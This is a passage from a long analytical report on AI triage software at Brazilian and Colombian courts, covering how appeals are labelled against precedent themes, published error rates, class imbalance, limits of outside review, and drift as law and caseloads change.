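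The researchers trained the models on cases up to 2015 and tested them on cases from 2018 to 2022. In one version a model received only the facts of the case, as it would during triage, and in the other it received the court's legal reasoning, which exists only after judgment. The scores below are macro-F1, out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall for one category, and the macro average gives every category equal weight, so the rare critical cases count as much as the common ones.

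| What the model predicts | From | Best trained model | Always choosing the commonest label | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading decision or not | Facts | 58.1 | 49.1 | 36.2 |
| Leading decision or not | Reasoning | 70.8 | 49.2 | 36.0 |
| Citation level, 1 to 4 | Facts | 25.8 | 11.8 | 24.1 |
| Citation level, 1 to 4 | Reasoning | 29.1 | 11.8 | 25.7 |

The best model was fairly good at recognising leading decisions when it was given the court's reasoning. Given only the facts, it did only somewhat better than a program that labels every case unimportant, and it was barely better than guessing on citation levels. Real triage would probably be even harder, because the facts in this data set come from judgments, where the court has already sorted out what matters, while a registry has to work from the parties' own accounts.

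GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were not trained on the task, mostly did worse than the smaller models that were. When predicting leading decisions from the facts, GPT-3.5 scored 46.6, lower than the program that always gives the same answer. Both models are several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The low scores for predicting citations may also be partly unavoidable for any model, because the number of citations depends on disputes that have not yet happened.

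Stern and colleagues discussed the labels at length with lawyers and still call the task "somewhat artificial". They also warn that a classifier could carry forward biases in past decisions. If the court has rarely published leading decisions on prison conditions, for example, the model will learn to predict that such cases are seldom critical, and its predictions will match the labels.

### A claim for a costly medicine

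Brazilian courts hear many claims for medicines, and several STF themes cover them. Theme 6 concerns whether the state must supply a high-cost medicine to a seriously ill person who cannot afford it. Theme 500 covers medicines that Anvisa, the national regulator, has not registered. Theme 1234 covers medicines that Anvisa has registered but the public health system, SUS, has not adopted. It deals with which courts hear these claims and whether the federal government must be a defendant.

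The STF has answered all three. In 2019 it ruled under Theme 500 that courts generally cannot order the supply of an unregistered medicine. They can make an exception if Anvisa has taken unreasonably long over an application, a respected foreign agency has registered the medicine and Brazil has no registered substitute. The patient must then sue the federal government. In September 2024 the STF ruled under Theme 6 that courts generally cannot order a medicine that is missing from the SUS lists either, whatever it costs. They can make an exception if the patient meets conditions that include strong clinical evidence, the lack of a suitable alternative in SUS and a flaw or delay in the decision on whether SUS should adopt the medicine. Under Theme 1234, decided the same month, claims go to the federal courts if a year's treatment costs at least 210 times the monthly minimum wage.

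Suppose that in 2025 a woman sues her state government, in a state court, for a medicine that costs well over that amount and that SUS does not supply. Anvisa registers the medicine after she sues, while the case is still pending. She wins, and the state appeals to the STF. Most of the documents in the file date from before the registration and describe the medicine as unregistered.

| Label | What the lower court would have to examine | Effect on the patient |
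|---|---|---|
| Theme 500 | Anvisa's delay, foreign registration, registered substitutes | Her claim may fail because she sued only the state |
| Theme 6 | Clinical evidence, alternatives in SUS, the decision not to adopt the medicine, her means | She may need new evidence, but the date of registration no longer matters |
| Theme 1234 | The annual cost and the proper defendants | The case moves to a federal court, with nothing settled about the medicine |
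| Themes 6 and 1234 | Both sets of questions | The case moves, and the federal court then applies the conditions of Theme 6 |
| No theme | Nothing yet | The appeal stays at the STF, which may decide it alone or open a new theme |

The pair of themes fits best because the medicine is now registered and the two rulings answer different questions about the same claim. A program that gives each appeal a single label cannot assign both themes. One that relies on wording may well choose Theme 500, since most of the file is about the medicine's earlier lack of registration.

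The themes' official titles can also mislead. The title of Theme 6 mentions high-cost medicines, but the ruling applies regardless of the medicine's cost. A program that compares appeals with the titles would underrate Theme 6 when a patient asks for a cheap medicine outside the lists. Using the text of the ruling instead would correct this, but the ruling is long and shares much of its vocabulary with the other two rulings.

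"No theme" is also a serious option, because none of the three rulings was written for a medicine that is registered halfway through a case. The state could argue that a court should judge the claim on the facts as they stood when the woman sued. She could reply that an order to supply a medicine should depend on the medicine's status when the order is made. The STF has already separated one group of claims from Theme 500 for a comparable reason. In 2021, under Theme 1161, it set different conditions for unregistered medicines that Anvisa allows patients to import. Before that, a clerk who filed such an appeal under Theme 500 would have followed the theme's wording but sent the patient to a rule that the court later found unsuitable.

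### The STJ's relevance filter

The STJ must now apply an equally open test to almost the whole of federal law. A 2022 constitutional amendment created its relevance filter but left the details to a later statute, so the filter had no effect for four years. Senado Notícias' *Sancionada lei que cria 'filtro de relevância' para desafogar STJ* (2026) reports that the president signed that statute, Law 15.484, without vetoes on 4 August 2026. It took effect on 3 September.

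A special appeal must now meet the same test as general repercussion, which requires economic, political, social or legal relevance beyond the parties' own interests. The appellant must argue this in a separate section of the appeal, and an appeal without that section is inadmissible. The court can refuse an appeal as irrelevant only if two thirds of the members of the body that would judge it agree. If the court accepts the question, the justice in charge can suspend similar cases nationwide for six months, and the suspension can be extended once for another six months.

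The constitution presumes relevance in five situations: criminal cases, cases of misconduct in public office, claims worth more than 500 times the minimum wage, cases that could bar someone from standing for election, and rulings that contradict the STJ's dominant case law. The original 2012 proposal had no such list, and senators added it later, according to Frederico's study for the Senate, *A relevância da questão de direito federal infraconstitucional* (2026).

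For anyone automating the filter, these criteria differ greatly in how consistently people could label them. The court's records already show whether a case is criminal, and usually which statute lies behind a misconduct case, so two clerks would nearly always agree. A claim's stated value is just as easy to compare with the limit. But Batista notes in *O microssistema normativo da relevância da questão federal* that the STJ's new rules let the court correct the value on its own initiative and then deny the presumption, so the court may not use the value in the file. He sees this as the greatest tension between the rules and the constitution.

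Labelling possible exclusion from elections takes more legal knowledge, since the labeller has to know which findings lead to a ban. The fifth presumption, that a ruling contradicts dominant case law, is harder still. Someone has to establish what the dominant view is and then decide whether the ruling departs from it or deals with a different situation, which is often exactly what the parties are arguing about. Two careful lawyers could disagree about relevance in general for a large share of appeals, and only a body of decided examples would bring them closer to agreement.

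The criteria that are easiest to label tend to be the least informative about a case's importance. Osna (2026), in *O problema dos critérios constitucionais de presunção de relevância*, criticises the limit of 500 minimum wages as unconnected to the filter's purpose, which is to let the STJ concentrate on developing the law. A commercial claim above the limit is presumed relevant even if it depends on one badly drafted clause, while a party with a small consumer claim must argue for its relevance even if it raises a question that millions of people share.

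Examples from the STF would help only partly. It had issued 1,428 general repercussion rulings by August 2026, but Frederico urges caution in borrowing its solutions, because the STF deals with a narrower body of law, where it is easier to agree on relevance. The STJ made its own past decisions before relevance was a requirement.

The new rules also give the word "relevant" two uses. According to Batista, the STJ can use an appeal to set a binding precedent or decide it for the parties alone. Neither the constitution nor the law provides for the second option, but he considers it necessary because otherwise every admitted appeal would produce a binding precedent. Anyone labelling training data would therefore have to specify whether "relevant" means important enough to hear or important enough to set a binding precedent.

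Lawyers were uneasy about the filter even before the president signed it, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Filtro de processos inspirado no STF promete desafogar STJ e preocupa advogados* (2026). Some of their later objections concern the STJ's rules for implementing it. Neves (2026), in *Presunção de relevância da questão federal e o Regimento Interno do STJ*, argues that these rules may have tacitly abolished the presumptions. Batista reads them as keeping the presumptions but still requiring the appellant to argue relevance. If Neves is right, the criteria that clerks and software could apply most reliably no longer guarantee that an appeal will be treated as relevant.

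Another objection concerns appeals that the court considers outside its jurisdiction. Before voting on relevance, the STJ decides by absolute majority whether the question falls within its jurisdiction, and a negative answer has the same effects as a finding of irrelevance. Batista warned in August that this allows a smaller majority to achieve what the constitution reserves for two thirds. In November, *A primeira tese negativa da relevância alcança quem a lei poupou* (Quirino Bisneto, 2026) reported that the first negative ruling under the new system had since taken this route. The appeal was older than the law, and lower courts can now use the ruling to block other appeals from parties who never had to show relevance.

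If the records list this early case simply as a negative relevance ruling, a model later trained on the STJ's results will learn it as an example of an unimportant question, even though the court never found the question unimportant. A separate label for lack of jurisdiction would avoid the problem, and would be much easier to introduce now than after thousands of such rulings.

By the end of 2026 the filter was in force but had little track record. The Senate's news service cites an estimate that it could cut special appeals by 40%. The STJ made over 75,000 decisions on such appeals in 2025, so a 40% cut would mean about 30,000 fewer a year. This is modest next to the court's total intake, and larger reductions would have to come from challenges to refused appeals, which the law also restricts.

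The STJ has meanwhile prepared to sort appeals on a large scale. Since June its rules have required appeals to include a summary of the facts, legal grounds, requests and statutes involved, and Batista expects automated tools to use these summaries. He notes that, under an August instruction, the summary helps identify and group appeals and is separate from the admissibility test. He also says the new system still lacks safeguards, including human supervision of AI-assisted triage.

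### Is sorting a form of legal interpretation?

All this work is arguably interpretation. To place an appeal under a theme, someone has to decide which question the appeal raises and how far the STF's answer reaches. Lawyers argue about both in court, and judges normally give reasons when they settle such arguments. *Supreme robot*, a Brazilian article on the STF's use of AI to identify general repercussion, treats the subject as one of judicial power and the reasons for a decision as a means of holding the court to account. VICTOR only matches appeals to existing themes, but the point about reasons applies to matching too, because the labels come without any.

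Colombia's Constitutional Court similarly regards its own selection of cases as a judicial act, never an administrative one. Its written selection criteria date from 2015, after a justice was accused of taking bribes to influence which tutelas the court chose, an accusation that makes sense only if selection involves judgment.

The opposing argument is that court staff sorted cases long before they had software, under tests that were just as vague, including the four adjectives in the general repercussion test. The law students who summarise tutelas in Colombia do not decide what the constitution means, and the justices can look at any file. On this view, a label is a clerk's note, and software only speeds up the writing. A duty to give reasons for each label would also be unworkable at the Colombian court's volume.

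The medicine claim can support either view, depending on its facts. Suppose Anvisa had registered the medicine ten years before the patient sued, and SUS had never adopted it. Any trained analyst would assign Themes 6 and 1234 after checking Anvisa's register, the SUS list and the medicine's price. The justices interpreted the law when they decided those themes, and the analyst applies the result. This seems to be clerical work, and a program that did it well would not take over any of the judges' role.

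In the version where registration is granted during the case, the analyst must decide which date counts before choosing between Theme 500 and Theme 6. The rulings leave that open, so choosing the label means choosing a legal answer. A defender of the clerical view can still reply that an analyst who notices the difficulty will ask a justice, as staff have always done, but this depends on someone noticing it. If "no registration" appears on many pages, a classifier may give Theme 500 a high score, and the appeal will appear to match when the analyst checks the suggestion.

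AI triage also differs from earlier practice in how far a choice spreads. When one analyst takes a debatable view of the registration date, it affects the files on that analyst's desk, and a colleague may take the other view. Once that view is in the training labels or the instruction, it affects every similar appeal. It then works much like a general rule, even though no justice has approved it. The precedent of human clerks is therefore a good defence of individual labels in ordinary cases, but a weaker defence of the specification.

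Judges could approve the specification without reviewing every label. Colombia's rules already set up a similar arrangement for manual work, in which the staff unit sets common guidelines for the case summaries and the full chamber must endorse any new methodology. For the medicine appeals, the STF's justices could state in one sentence whether the date of filing or the date of judgment counts, and both the analysts and the software could then apply that rule.

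## Error: what tests and outside reviews have found

Software can apply even a good specification badly. Evidence on how often this happens comes from three sources. Researchers test models on stored case files that people have already labelled. Courts report figures for the systems they use. Outsiders review those systems with whatever access they can get.

Tests on stored files are the most detailed, but they mostly cover research models rather than the versions courts use. A court's figures describe the real system, but the court decides what to count. Outside reviewers are independent, but those who studied VICTOR and PretorIA worked mainly from documents and the courts' answers, without the software's output for individual cases.

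### Recognising documents

Much of the published testing on VICTOR's data concerns an early step, identifying what kind of document a file contains. Braz, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court*, used 6,814 documents that four lawyers had labelled by hand as appellate rulings, constitutional appeals, challenges to refused appeals, court orders, trial judgments or "others". Their neural network read roughly the first 1,000 words of each document, usually about a page.

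It sorted 574 of the 682 test documents correctly, or 84%, and its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was also 84 out of 100. It did best on trial judgments, identifying 104 of 110, and worst on the constitutional appeals themselves, identifying 44 of 63. It misclassified 12 of those appeals as challenges to a refusal. The two are easy to confuse because a litigant who challenges a refusal is still trying to get the same appeal heard.

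*VICTOR: a dataset for Brazilian legal documents classification* (Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger collection of 45,532 appeals with 4.6 million pages, for which court staff labeled the document types. The researchers scored each page separately. About 91% of the test pages in the main version were "others", such as certificates and evidence, so the researchers reported one average that weights each class by its number of pages and another that counts all six classes equally. A program that always answers "others" would score 87 on the first average and 16 on the second.

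Their best models for single pages scored about 95 and 71. The researchers then added a step that takes neighbouring pages into account, since a page of an appeal usually follows another page of the same appeal. This raised the equal average to 75. Even so, the model put about 45% of the first pages of constitutional appeals into "others". It recognised about two thirds of the later pages, so it would rarely miss a whole appeal.

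Poor scans, stamps, handwriting and the varied layouts of Brazilian court documents explain some of these mistakes. *Sequence-aware multimodal page classification of Brazilian legal documents* (2022) reports better results on a smaller version of the same collection, using page images and page order as well as the text.

### How a failing model can be 96% accurate

Bertho (2025) used the smaller version to compare older classifiers with two language models in *Arquiteturas híbridas explicáveis com modelos lineares e LLMs para classificação de peças*, an undergraduate thesis at the Federal University of São Carlos (UFSCar). Bertho joined the pages of each document into one text. The test set had 25,303 documents, including 24,194 "others". The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

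| Document type | Number in test set | Naive Bayes | SVM | Gemma 3 (270 million) | Gemma 3 (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appellate ruling | 197 | 49 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Challenge to a refused appeal | 203 | 0 | 61 | 58 | 61 |
| Court order on admissibility | 146 | 30 | 76 | 78 | 73 |
| Constitutional appeal | 301 | 5 | 75 | 78 | 82 |
| Trial judgment | 262 | 25 | 88 | 89 | 86 |
| Others | 24,194 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
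| Average of the six classes | | 34 | 82 | 83 | 82 |
| Accuracy | | 96.14% | 98.02% | 98.25% | 98.35% |

Naive Bayes, a simple and long-established classifier, labelled about 96% of the documents correctly but missed all 203 challenges to a refused appeal. Labelling every document "others" would have been correct for 95.6% of them, only about 130 documents fewer than Naive Bayes got right.

The method gives each class a score and picks the highest:

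score = share of the class in the training data × how typical each word of the document is of that class

"Others" made up 95.6% of Bertho's training documents and challenges only 0.7%. Before the model takes a document's words into account, it therefore treats "others" as about 140 times as likely as a challenge. Distinctive words can outweigh this difference, but only if the model has learned how distinctive they are, and it had just 266 challenges to learn from.

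Smoothing probably made things worse. It adds a small constant to every word count so that Naive Bayes does not rule out a class because of a word it has never seen there. Bertho's models used up to 200,000 words and two-word phrases. With so few examples of the rare classes, the added constants can outweigh the real counts and make those classes look alike. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a very small constant, 0.001, on the same smaller collection, and their Naive Bayes scored 36 on challenges. But they scored pages, among which "others" was slightly less dominant, so the comparison supports this explanation without proving it.

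The SVM, or support vector machine, gives each word a weight for or against a class. It did far better, partly because Bertho made mistakes on rare classes count for more during training:

weight of a mistake = all training documents / (6 × training documents in the class)

This comes to 24.3 for a challenge and 0.17 for "others", so the SVM's penalty for overlooking a challenge was about 140 times its penalty for overlooking one of the "others". The setting is a convenient default that cancels out the imbalance between classes. It doesn't reflect a legal view of how serious each mistake is, although a court could choose the weights on that basis.

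Google's two Gemma 3 language models hardly improved on the SVM. Bertho explains that document types have characteristic words, which simple methods already pick up. The SVM also had the advantage of using each document's full text, while the Gemma models read only the first 768 or 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Both Gemma models are tiny by current standards, so the result does not show how a leading model would perform.

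Bertho also asked the larger Gemma model, in its chat version, to explain the SVM's labels. The prompt contained an excerpt from the document, the label and the ten terms that had influenced the SVM most, and it asked the model to refer to those terms. On average, 79% of them appeared in the explanation, which is unsurprising given that instruction. The prompt also told the model to explain why the document fitted the label, whether or not the label was right, so an analyst using such a tool could get a fluent justification for a mistake.

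### Matching appeals to themes

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested how well models identify the themes of an appeal, using 28 of the STF's most frequent themes and one further class for all the rest. An appeal could have more than one theme. Of the three methods with scores reported for each theme, the strongest was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. On the largest version of the collection, its F1 score was 98 for Theme 729 but only 69 for Theme 232. For Theme 6, on costly medicines, XGBoost scored 78, Naive Bayes 66 and an SVM 62.

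The medicine claim in the previous section depended on the choice between Theme 6 and Theme 500, which covers unregistered medicines. Theme 500 was not among the 28 themes, so the test could not measure how well a model distinguishes the two. The researchers also divided the appeals randomly between training and testing, so the test does not show how the models would do on later years' cases.

The models did better when given every page than when given only the pages that the court's experts considered informative, which surprised the experts. Useful facts may be scattered through papers that an experienced analyst would skip. But a model can also pick up clues that merely tend to accompany a theme, such as a standard form that one public body always attaches. These clues raise the score on stored files but fail when another litigant brings the same legal question.

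*LegalAnalytics* describes a tool meant to show such clues. It sorts STF appeals by theme and highlights the passages behind each suggestion using LIME, a method that alters parts of a text to see how the model's answer changes. According to the abstract, dozens of legal experts tested the tool and gave consistently positive feedback. This is good evidence that they found it useful, but it doesn't show how often its suggestions were right. Highlighting a passage can help an analyst reject a bad match, but it can also draw attention away from the paragraph that makes the case different.

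The most informative tests on rare categories are those of GLARE, the method for matching appeals to the STJ's themes. Gregório and colleagues compared it with TRF2's existing search tool and with two classifiers trained on labelled appeals, XGBoost and logistic regression. The table shows how often each method's six suggestions included the one theme an expert had assigned to the appeal. For each trained classifier, it shows the better of two versions.

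| Test | GLARE | Logistic regression | XGBoost | TRF2's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,967 appeals | 76% | 95% | 91% | 35% |
| Mostly appeals on rare themes | 72% | 61% | 29% | Not tested |
| Themes absent from the training data | 69% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The trained classifiers were clearly better on themes with plenty of examples but fell behind on rare ones, XGBoost by a wide margin. The zeros in the last row were inevitable because these classifiers need labelled examples. But courts lack such examples whenever they open a new theme, and a single average over all appeals would hide the problem.

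The 76% is also a lenient measure, because it counts an appeal as a success if the right theme appears anywhere among the six suggestions. The paper also reports a mean average precision of 0.53 for GLARE. Since each appeal has one right theme, it contributes 1 to this average if that theme is listed first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/6, or 0 if it is missing. For the average to be 0.53 when 24% of appeals contribute nothing, the right theme must have come first for between 31% and 49% of appeals. That rate would be far too low for software that routed appeals by its first choice, although the list is useful to an analyst who reads all six suggestions.

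GLARE found the right theme 71% of the time when given the full appeal, and did better with its 15-sentence summary. In the VICTOR result, more text helped. The results probably differ because GLARE matches words without any training, so every irrelevant page adds misleading matches, while a trained classifier can learn to ignore those pages.

Tinarrage and colleagues found another weakness of average scores. In their study of binding precedents at the STF, a method based on word frequencies scored slightly better on the usual measures than two neural networks, one of them a language model built for long documents. But the networks detected some important legal events that the simpler method missed. The researchers noticed this by reading decisions and plotting how many decisions each model found over time.

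The researchers had to check by hand because their labelled decisions all cited a binding precedent, while the decisions they wanted to find did not, and many of those were older than the precedent. The two groups differed in wording even after the researchers removed the citations, and relevant decisions were not equally common in both, so good scores on the labelled group did not guarantee good results on the other. A court has the same difficulty if it trains a model on appeals that analysts have assigned to a theme and then uses it to look for appeals the analysts overlooked.

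### Where the quoted figures come from

Two figures for VICTOR measure different things, so they do not show an improvement from 84% to around 90%. In 2018, Braz and colleagues measured 84% for document types against labels from four lawyers. The STF's technology department gave the figure of around 90%, which is for themes, in a June 2025 reply to Coelho sent through the court's ombudsman.

The 90% rate covers only the themes that were then arriving most often. When asked how the court checks this rate, the department said only that users with legal expertise "do the curation". It did not say how many appeals the rate was based on, what period it covered, or whether it was precision or recall. The two could differ widely. Suppose 1,000 appeals belong under a theme, and VICTOR suggests that theme for 800 appeals, 720 of them correctly. Its precision is 90% (720 of 800), but its recall is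 72% (720 of 1,000). If the court checked only the suggestions, it would find the 90% precision but not the 280 appeals that VICTOR missed.

Two other features could inflate the rate. VICTOR stops making suggestions for themes that seldom arrive, so it cannot make wrong suggestions on them. And if users see a suggestion before they make up their own minds, they may accept doubtful matches that they would not have proposed. The court could test for this by asking analysts to label a sample of appeals without seeing VICTOR's suggestions. The 90% may still be correct, and it is plausible for frequent themes given the scores that Luz de Araujo and colleagues reached with older methods, but it does not describe the system's performance on all appeals.

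The best-known figures for PretorIA come from the Prometea trial, in which the software reportedly went through 2,016 rulings in two minutes and picked out 32 as urgent. Saavedra and Upegui traced this claim to the developers' own publicity. The figures measure the software's speed but not its accuracy, because they don't show whether a lawyer would have chosen the same 32 rulings or how many of the other 1,984 were urgent.

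The Constitutional Court's own account of the trial was more sober. Its lessons include problems capturing data and reading natural language, and the risk that some variables could introduce bias. For PretorIA itself, the court's team compared the software's labels with hand-made ones and ran further tests in the second half of 2020, but Saavedra and Upegui's account does not give a success rate.

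A success rate for PretorIA would need to be broken down by category, because staff could learn little from an overall average about which searches they can rely on. A rule that searches for the name of a particular procedure will probably work well, but a rule for unreasonable delay in treatment has to match many ways of describing it.

### What outsiders could inspect

Saavedra and Upegui reviewed PretorIA before it entered service, without access to its source code. They used agreements and other project documents, the court's replies to information requests, and an interview with the court's secretary general and technical team. The court said it would publish the code but had not yet received it from its supplier, and that tutorials would have to wait until the system was in use.

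The reviewers spent much of their work establishing what the system was. In March 2019, a professor involved in the project told a Colombian legal newspaper that the court was the first supreme court to apply Prometea actively. By then the trial had ended, and development of the court's own system, PretorIA, had not begun. Academics and civil society groups questioned the transparency of a process that looked advanced, and the organisation Datasketch wrote that the system's scope and its effect on fundamental rights were unknown. The reviewers cleared up the confusion between Prometea and PretorIA, and judged the court's development of its own system to be long but well thought out.

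The reviewers saw no direct threat to individual rights. They argued that nobody is entitled to have a tutela reviewed by the Constitutional Court, and that each litigant has already had access to two levels of decision. This is legally correct but sets a low standard, because a patient whose ruling lacks the right label can lose a real chance of review, even without a right to it. Saavedra and Upegui themselves point out that the court sometimes extends a ruling to everyone in the same situation, so losing that chance can also affect people who never filed a claim. They therefore wanted someone to monitor how staff used the system after launch.

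Coelho reviewed VICTOR when the system was seven years old, but had narrower access in some ways. Coelho first sent the court eleven questions on 5 May 2025 and followed up twice. On 30 May the court replied that such requests had to go through its ombudsman. Answers to all eleven questions arrived on 11 June, after 27 working days, most of them a sentence or two long.

Coelho concluded that VICTOR had made the court faster but that the public could not judge its mistakes. Coelho asks who holds the software's stored suggestions and for how long, and who checks the analysts who are supposed to check VICTOR. The dissertation also describes how a faulty match could keep out one appeal when the court has admitted another on the same question. It documents no such case, and Coelho had no data that could confirm one or rule it out. Coelho warns that the staff members' answers reflect their own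 views and may not describe the whole system.

The court's defence is that analysts supervise every assignment. This is a serious argument if they regularly reject bad suggestions. If they accept nearly everything, either the suggestions are excellent or the checking is superficial, and it is impossible to tell which from the acceptance rate alone. Coelho did not ask how often analysts disagree with VICTOR, and the court did not volunteer the figure.

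Neither review measured how many cases were put on the wrong track. The tests on stored files did not either, because they only compare a model's labels with human labels and do not cover what a court does with them. The published error rates therefore do not show how many litigants have lost a hearing, waited in the wrong queue or had the wrong ruling applied to them.

### Why the two directions of error differ

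Sorting software can let a weak appeal through, or it can filter out one that deserved a hearing. The first mistake mainly wastes reading time. Braz and colleagues cite an STF estimate from before VICTOR that staff needed 22,000 hours to analyse the roughly 42,000 cases arriving every six months, or about half an hour per case. The mistake comes to light when someone reads the file, sees that the appeal is weak and rejects it, and later stages offer more chances to catch it. An appeal that wrongly reaches the STF's justices still has to survive their vote on general repercussion, and a weak tutela that staff propose still needs the two justices of the selection chamber to pick it.

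A deserving appeal that the software filters out has fewer such chances. Once it has been sent back to a lower court or left unselected, nobody at the high court has a reason to open it again. The litigant may object, but must first understand that the label was wrong. In Colombia, the officials who can ask for a second look must first learn of the case. If the appeal raised a new question, everyone else with the same problem also has to wait until another case raises it.

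Courts might use reading time to roughly weigh the two mistakes. A court that considers a missed new question nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag every appeal with a probability above 10% (see the section on specification). If staff spend half an hour reading each false alarm, this court treats a missed question as equivalent to losing four and a half hours of staff time. That seems very little for a question that could affect thousands of people. If the court considered a miss as bad as losing a 40-hour working week, a miss would be 80 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold would fall to 1/81, or about 1.2%.

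A low threshold can also harm litigants. If it sends 10,000 more appeals to be read in full, staff need another 5,000 hours, and other litigants wait longer, including some with urgent and well-founded claims. At the STJ, with its much larger caseload, reading everything that might matter would amount to having no filter. The choice of threshold therefore has to take reading time into account. But a court can see a growing workload in its monthly statistics and react to it, while wrongly filtered cases look the same there as correctly filtered ones.

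Which error rate matters more depends on what happens after the software attaches a label. When VICTOR matches an appeal to a theme and an analyst agrees, the appeal normally leaves the STF. A false match is therefore more dangerous than a missed one, which usually just means that an analyst has to find the theme without help. Precision matters most for VICTOR, and if the court's 90% is a precision figure, analysts have to catch the one suggestion in ten that is wrong. For PretorIA, missing labels matter more because they can keep rulings out of staff's search results, whereas a superfluous label only means spending a few minutes on an irrelevant ruling. The court would therefore need to know PretorIA's recall.

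## Drift: when cases, law or model change

The error rates in the previous section describe a system at one moment. A system that sorts well when a court adopts it can sort badly two years later, even if nobody has changed it. Drift is a change over time in how well a system's sorting fits the legal test, and it can result from changes in the cases, the law or the software.

### Three sources of drift

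Let x stand for the text of a case and y for the label it should get. The cases that reach a court then follow a distribution with two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the standard names for two kinds of change. Virtual drift is a change in the mix of incoming cases, P(x), and real drift is a change in the right label for a case with a given text, P(y|x). The system that assigns the labels can also change.

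Events outside a court often change the mix of cases. Ovcharov (2026) notes in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* that Ukrainian courts received a surge of desertion and draft evasion cases after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. A court can also change the mix itself. Tinarrage and colleagues point out that a new binding precedent may bring disputes to the STF on a topic it has never dealt with.

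"Virtual" drift can sharply lower a model's precision, because precision depends on how common a category is. Suppose a model finds 90% of the appeals that belong to a theme and wrongly attaches the theme to 2% of all other appeals. If 1,000 of 10,000 appeals belong to the theme, the model labels 900 correctly and 180 wrongly, so its precision is 83%. Two years later the dispute has died down, and only 200 of 10,000 appeals belong to the theme. The model now labels 180 correctly and 196 wrongly, so its precision is 48%. Although the law and the software have not changed, an analyst who has learned to trust the model's suggestions now receives more wrong ones than right ones.

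The right label for a given text changes when the law does. A judgment can change it in a day, while an idea such as "private life" shifts over decades. This kind of drift is harder to notice because finding it requires someone to label new cases. A court can count the files that mention desertion without asking a lawyer, but it needs a lawyer to judge whether last year's label still fits.

*What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining the model when P(y|x) changes, and collecting new data or reweighting the existing examples when P(x), the mix of cases, changes. Retraining when only the mix has changed wastes labels and can make the model's probabilities less reliable, which matters if a court routes cases by whether those probabilities pass a threshold.

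The system itself changes when someone replaces the model, edits its instructions, moves a threshold or installs a new text-extraction tool. Suppose a court buys better software for reading scanned pages, but the new version skips any text under a registry stamp. The classifier then receives a different text for the same appeal and may choose a different theme. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language model systems, offers a simple measure of such changes:

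D = share of cases for which version t and version t+1 choose different outcomes

If the two versions send 60 of the same 1,000 appeals down different tracks, D is 6%. The court then knows which 60 files to read, but not whether the new version is worse, since the old tracks may have been mistaken. D would miss a change that leaves the track the same, such as when both versions return an appeal to the lower court but under different themes.

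### How training labels become wrong

A new theme can make old labels wrong, even if they were correct when analysts assigned them. In 2021, a ruling moved some imported medicines from Theme 500 to Theme 1161. Suppose a model had already been trained on 1,000 appeals correctly labelled Theme 500, 150 of them about those medicines. After the ruling, those 150 labels would be wrong, and the model would have no examples labelled Theme 1161. If the court kept testing it against the stored labels, the model's score would stay the same. The STJ has the same problem because, as Gregório and colleagues note, its list of themes grows periodically with new legislation and social demands.

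The STF can also reverse its answer to an existing theme. Theme 1102 concerned the "whole-life review", in which pensioners asked to have their pensions recalculated under the permanent rule of the social security law when it was more favourable than a 1999 transition rule. The STF ruled for the pensioners on 1 December 2022. On 21 March 2024 it took the opposite view in two other cases, and on 26 November 2025 it reversed its answer to Theme 1102. TRF5, a federal appeals court in north-eastern Brazil, lists these dates and had 648 cases on hold under the theme (TRF5, 2025).

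Old labels remain correct after such a reversal if they record only the theme number, which stayed the same. A program that suggests only the number, as VICTOR does, would therefore still be right. A program that had learned how these appeals are decided would be wrong, because the social security agency's appeal against a judgment for the pensioner should fail under the 2022 answer but succeed under the 2025 answer.

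Even the date of the change is debatable. TRF5 quotes a later ruling in the 2024 cases, in which the STF expressly recognised that those cases had superseded the Theme 1102 answer. But the Theme 1102 case itself was still open, and the STF took 20 months to make the two consistent. Anyone labelling appeals from those months would have to decide which answer governed them. The litigation continued in 2026, when STF justice Dias Toffoli voted on the fourth successive motion for clarification in one of the 2024 cases.

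Older answers can also change. According to MPMG, the public prosecutor's office of Minas Gerais, the STJ decided Theme 65, on a compulsory loan charged on electricity, in August 2009. In November 2025 the STJ opened a partial revision of Themes 65, 66 and 67, on when the time limit for claiming some of the interest starts to run. TJSC notes that the STJ has not suspended other cases during the revision, so courts can keep producing labels based on an answer that may change.

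Amending a filter affects far more appeals than changing one theme. For instance, a defect checker trained before the STJ's relevance filter took effect would have learned that a special appeal needs no section on relevance.

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since been amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% at the Supreme Court. Half of the cases from the 2010s cited a section that was rewritten within five years.

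Many of these amendments make no difference to the answer. The researchers gave 13 language models questions from past cases, together with either the law in force at the time or the current text. With the current text, the models scored an average of 0.45 points out of 10 lower where the rule had changed, but no lower where only the wording had. The share of decisions that cite outdated law therefore overstates the share of labels that are wrong. A score based on whether the models cited the right sections did not show the drop, because a section can keep its number when its content changes.

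Language models that need no labelled examples have a similar weakness, since they learned the law from older texts. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) examined how models choose between versions of a statute and found that simple hints about timing made them more accurate, perhaps because the models were then less quick to favour the newer law. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models also had difficulty with overruled precedents, doing worse on older cases and relying on shortcuts, such as the fact that an earlier case cannot overrule a later one.

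### Testing on later cases

Researchers often split cases at random into training and test sets, so a model tested on a 2015 judgment may have been trained on others from the same year. A time-ordered split trains the model only on cases older than the test cases, which is closer to how a court would use it.

Medvedeva and colleagues (2019) compared the two in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*. Their model, a support vector machine, used the procedural history and facts in a judgment to predict whether the court had found a violation. They balanced the cases so that guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the prohibition of torture (Article 3), the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and the right to private life (Article 8).

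| Training cases | Test cases | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
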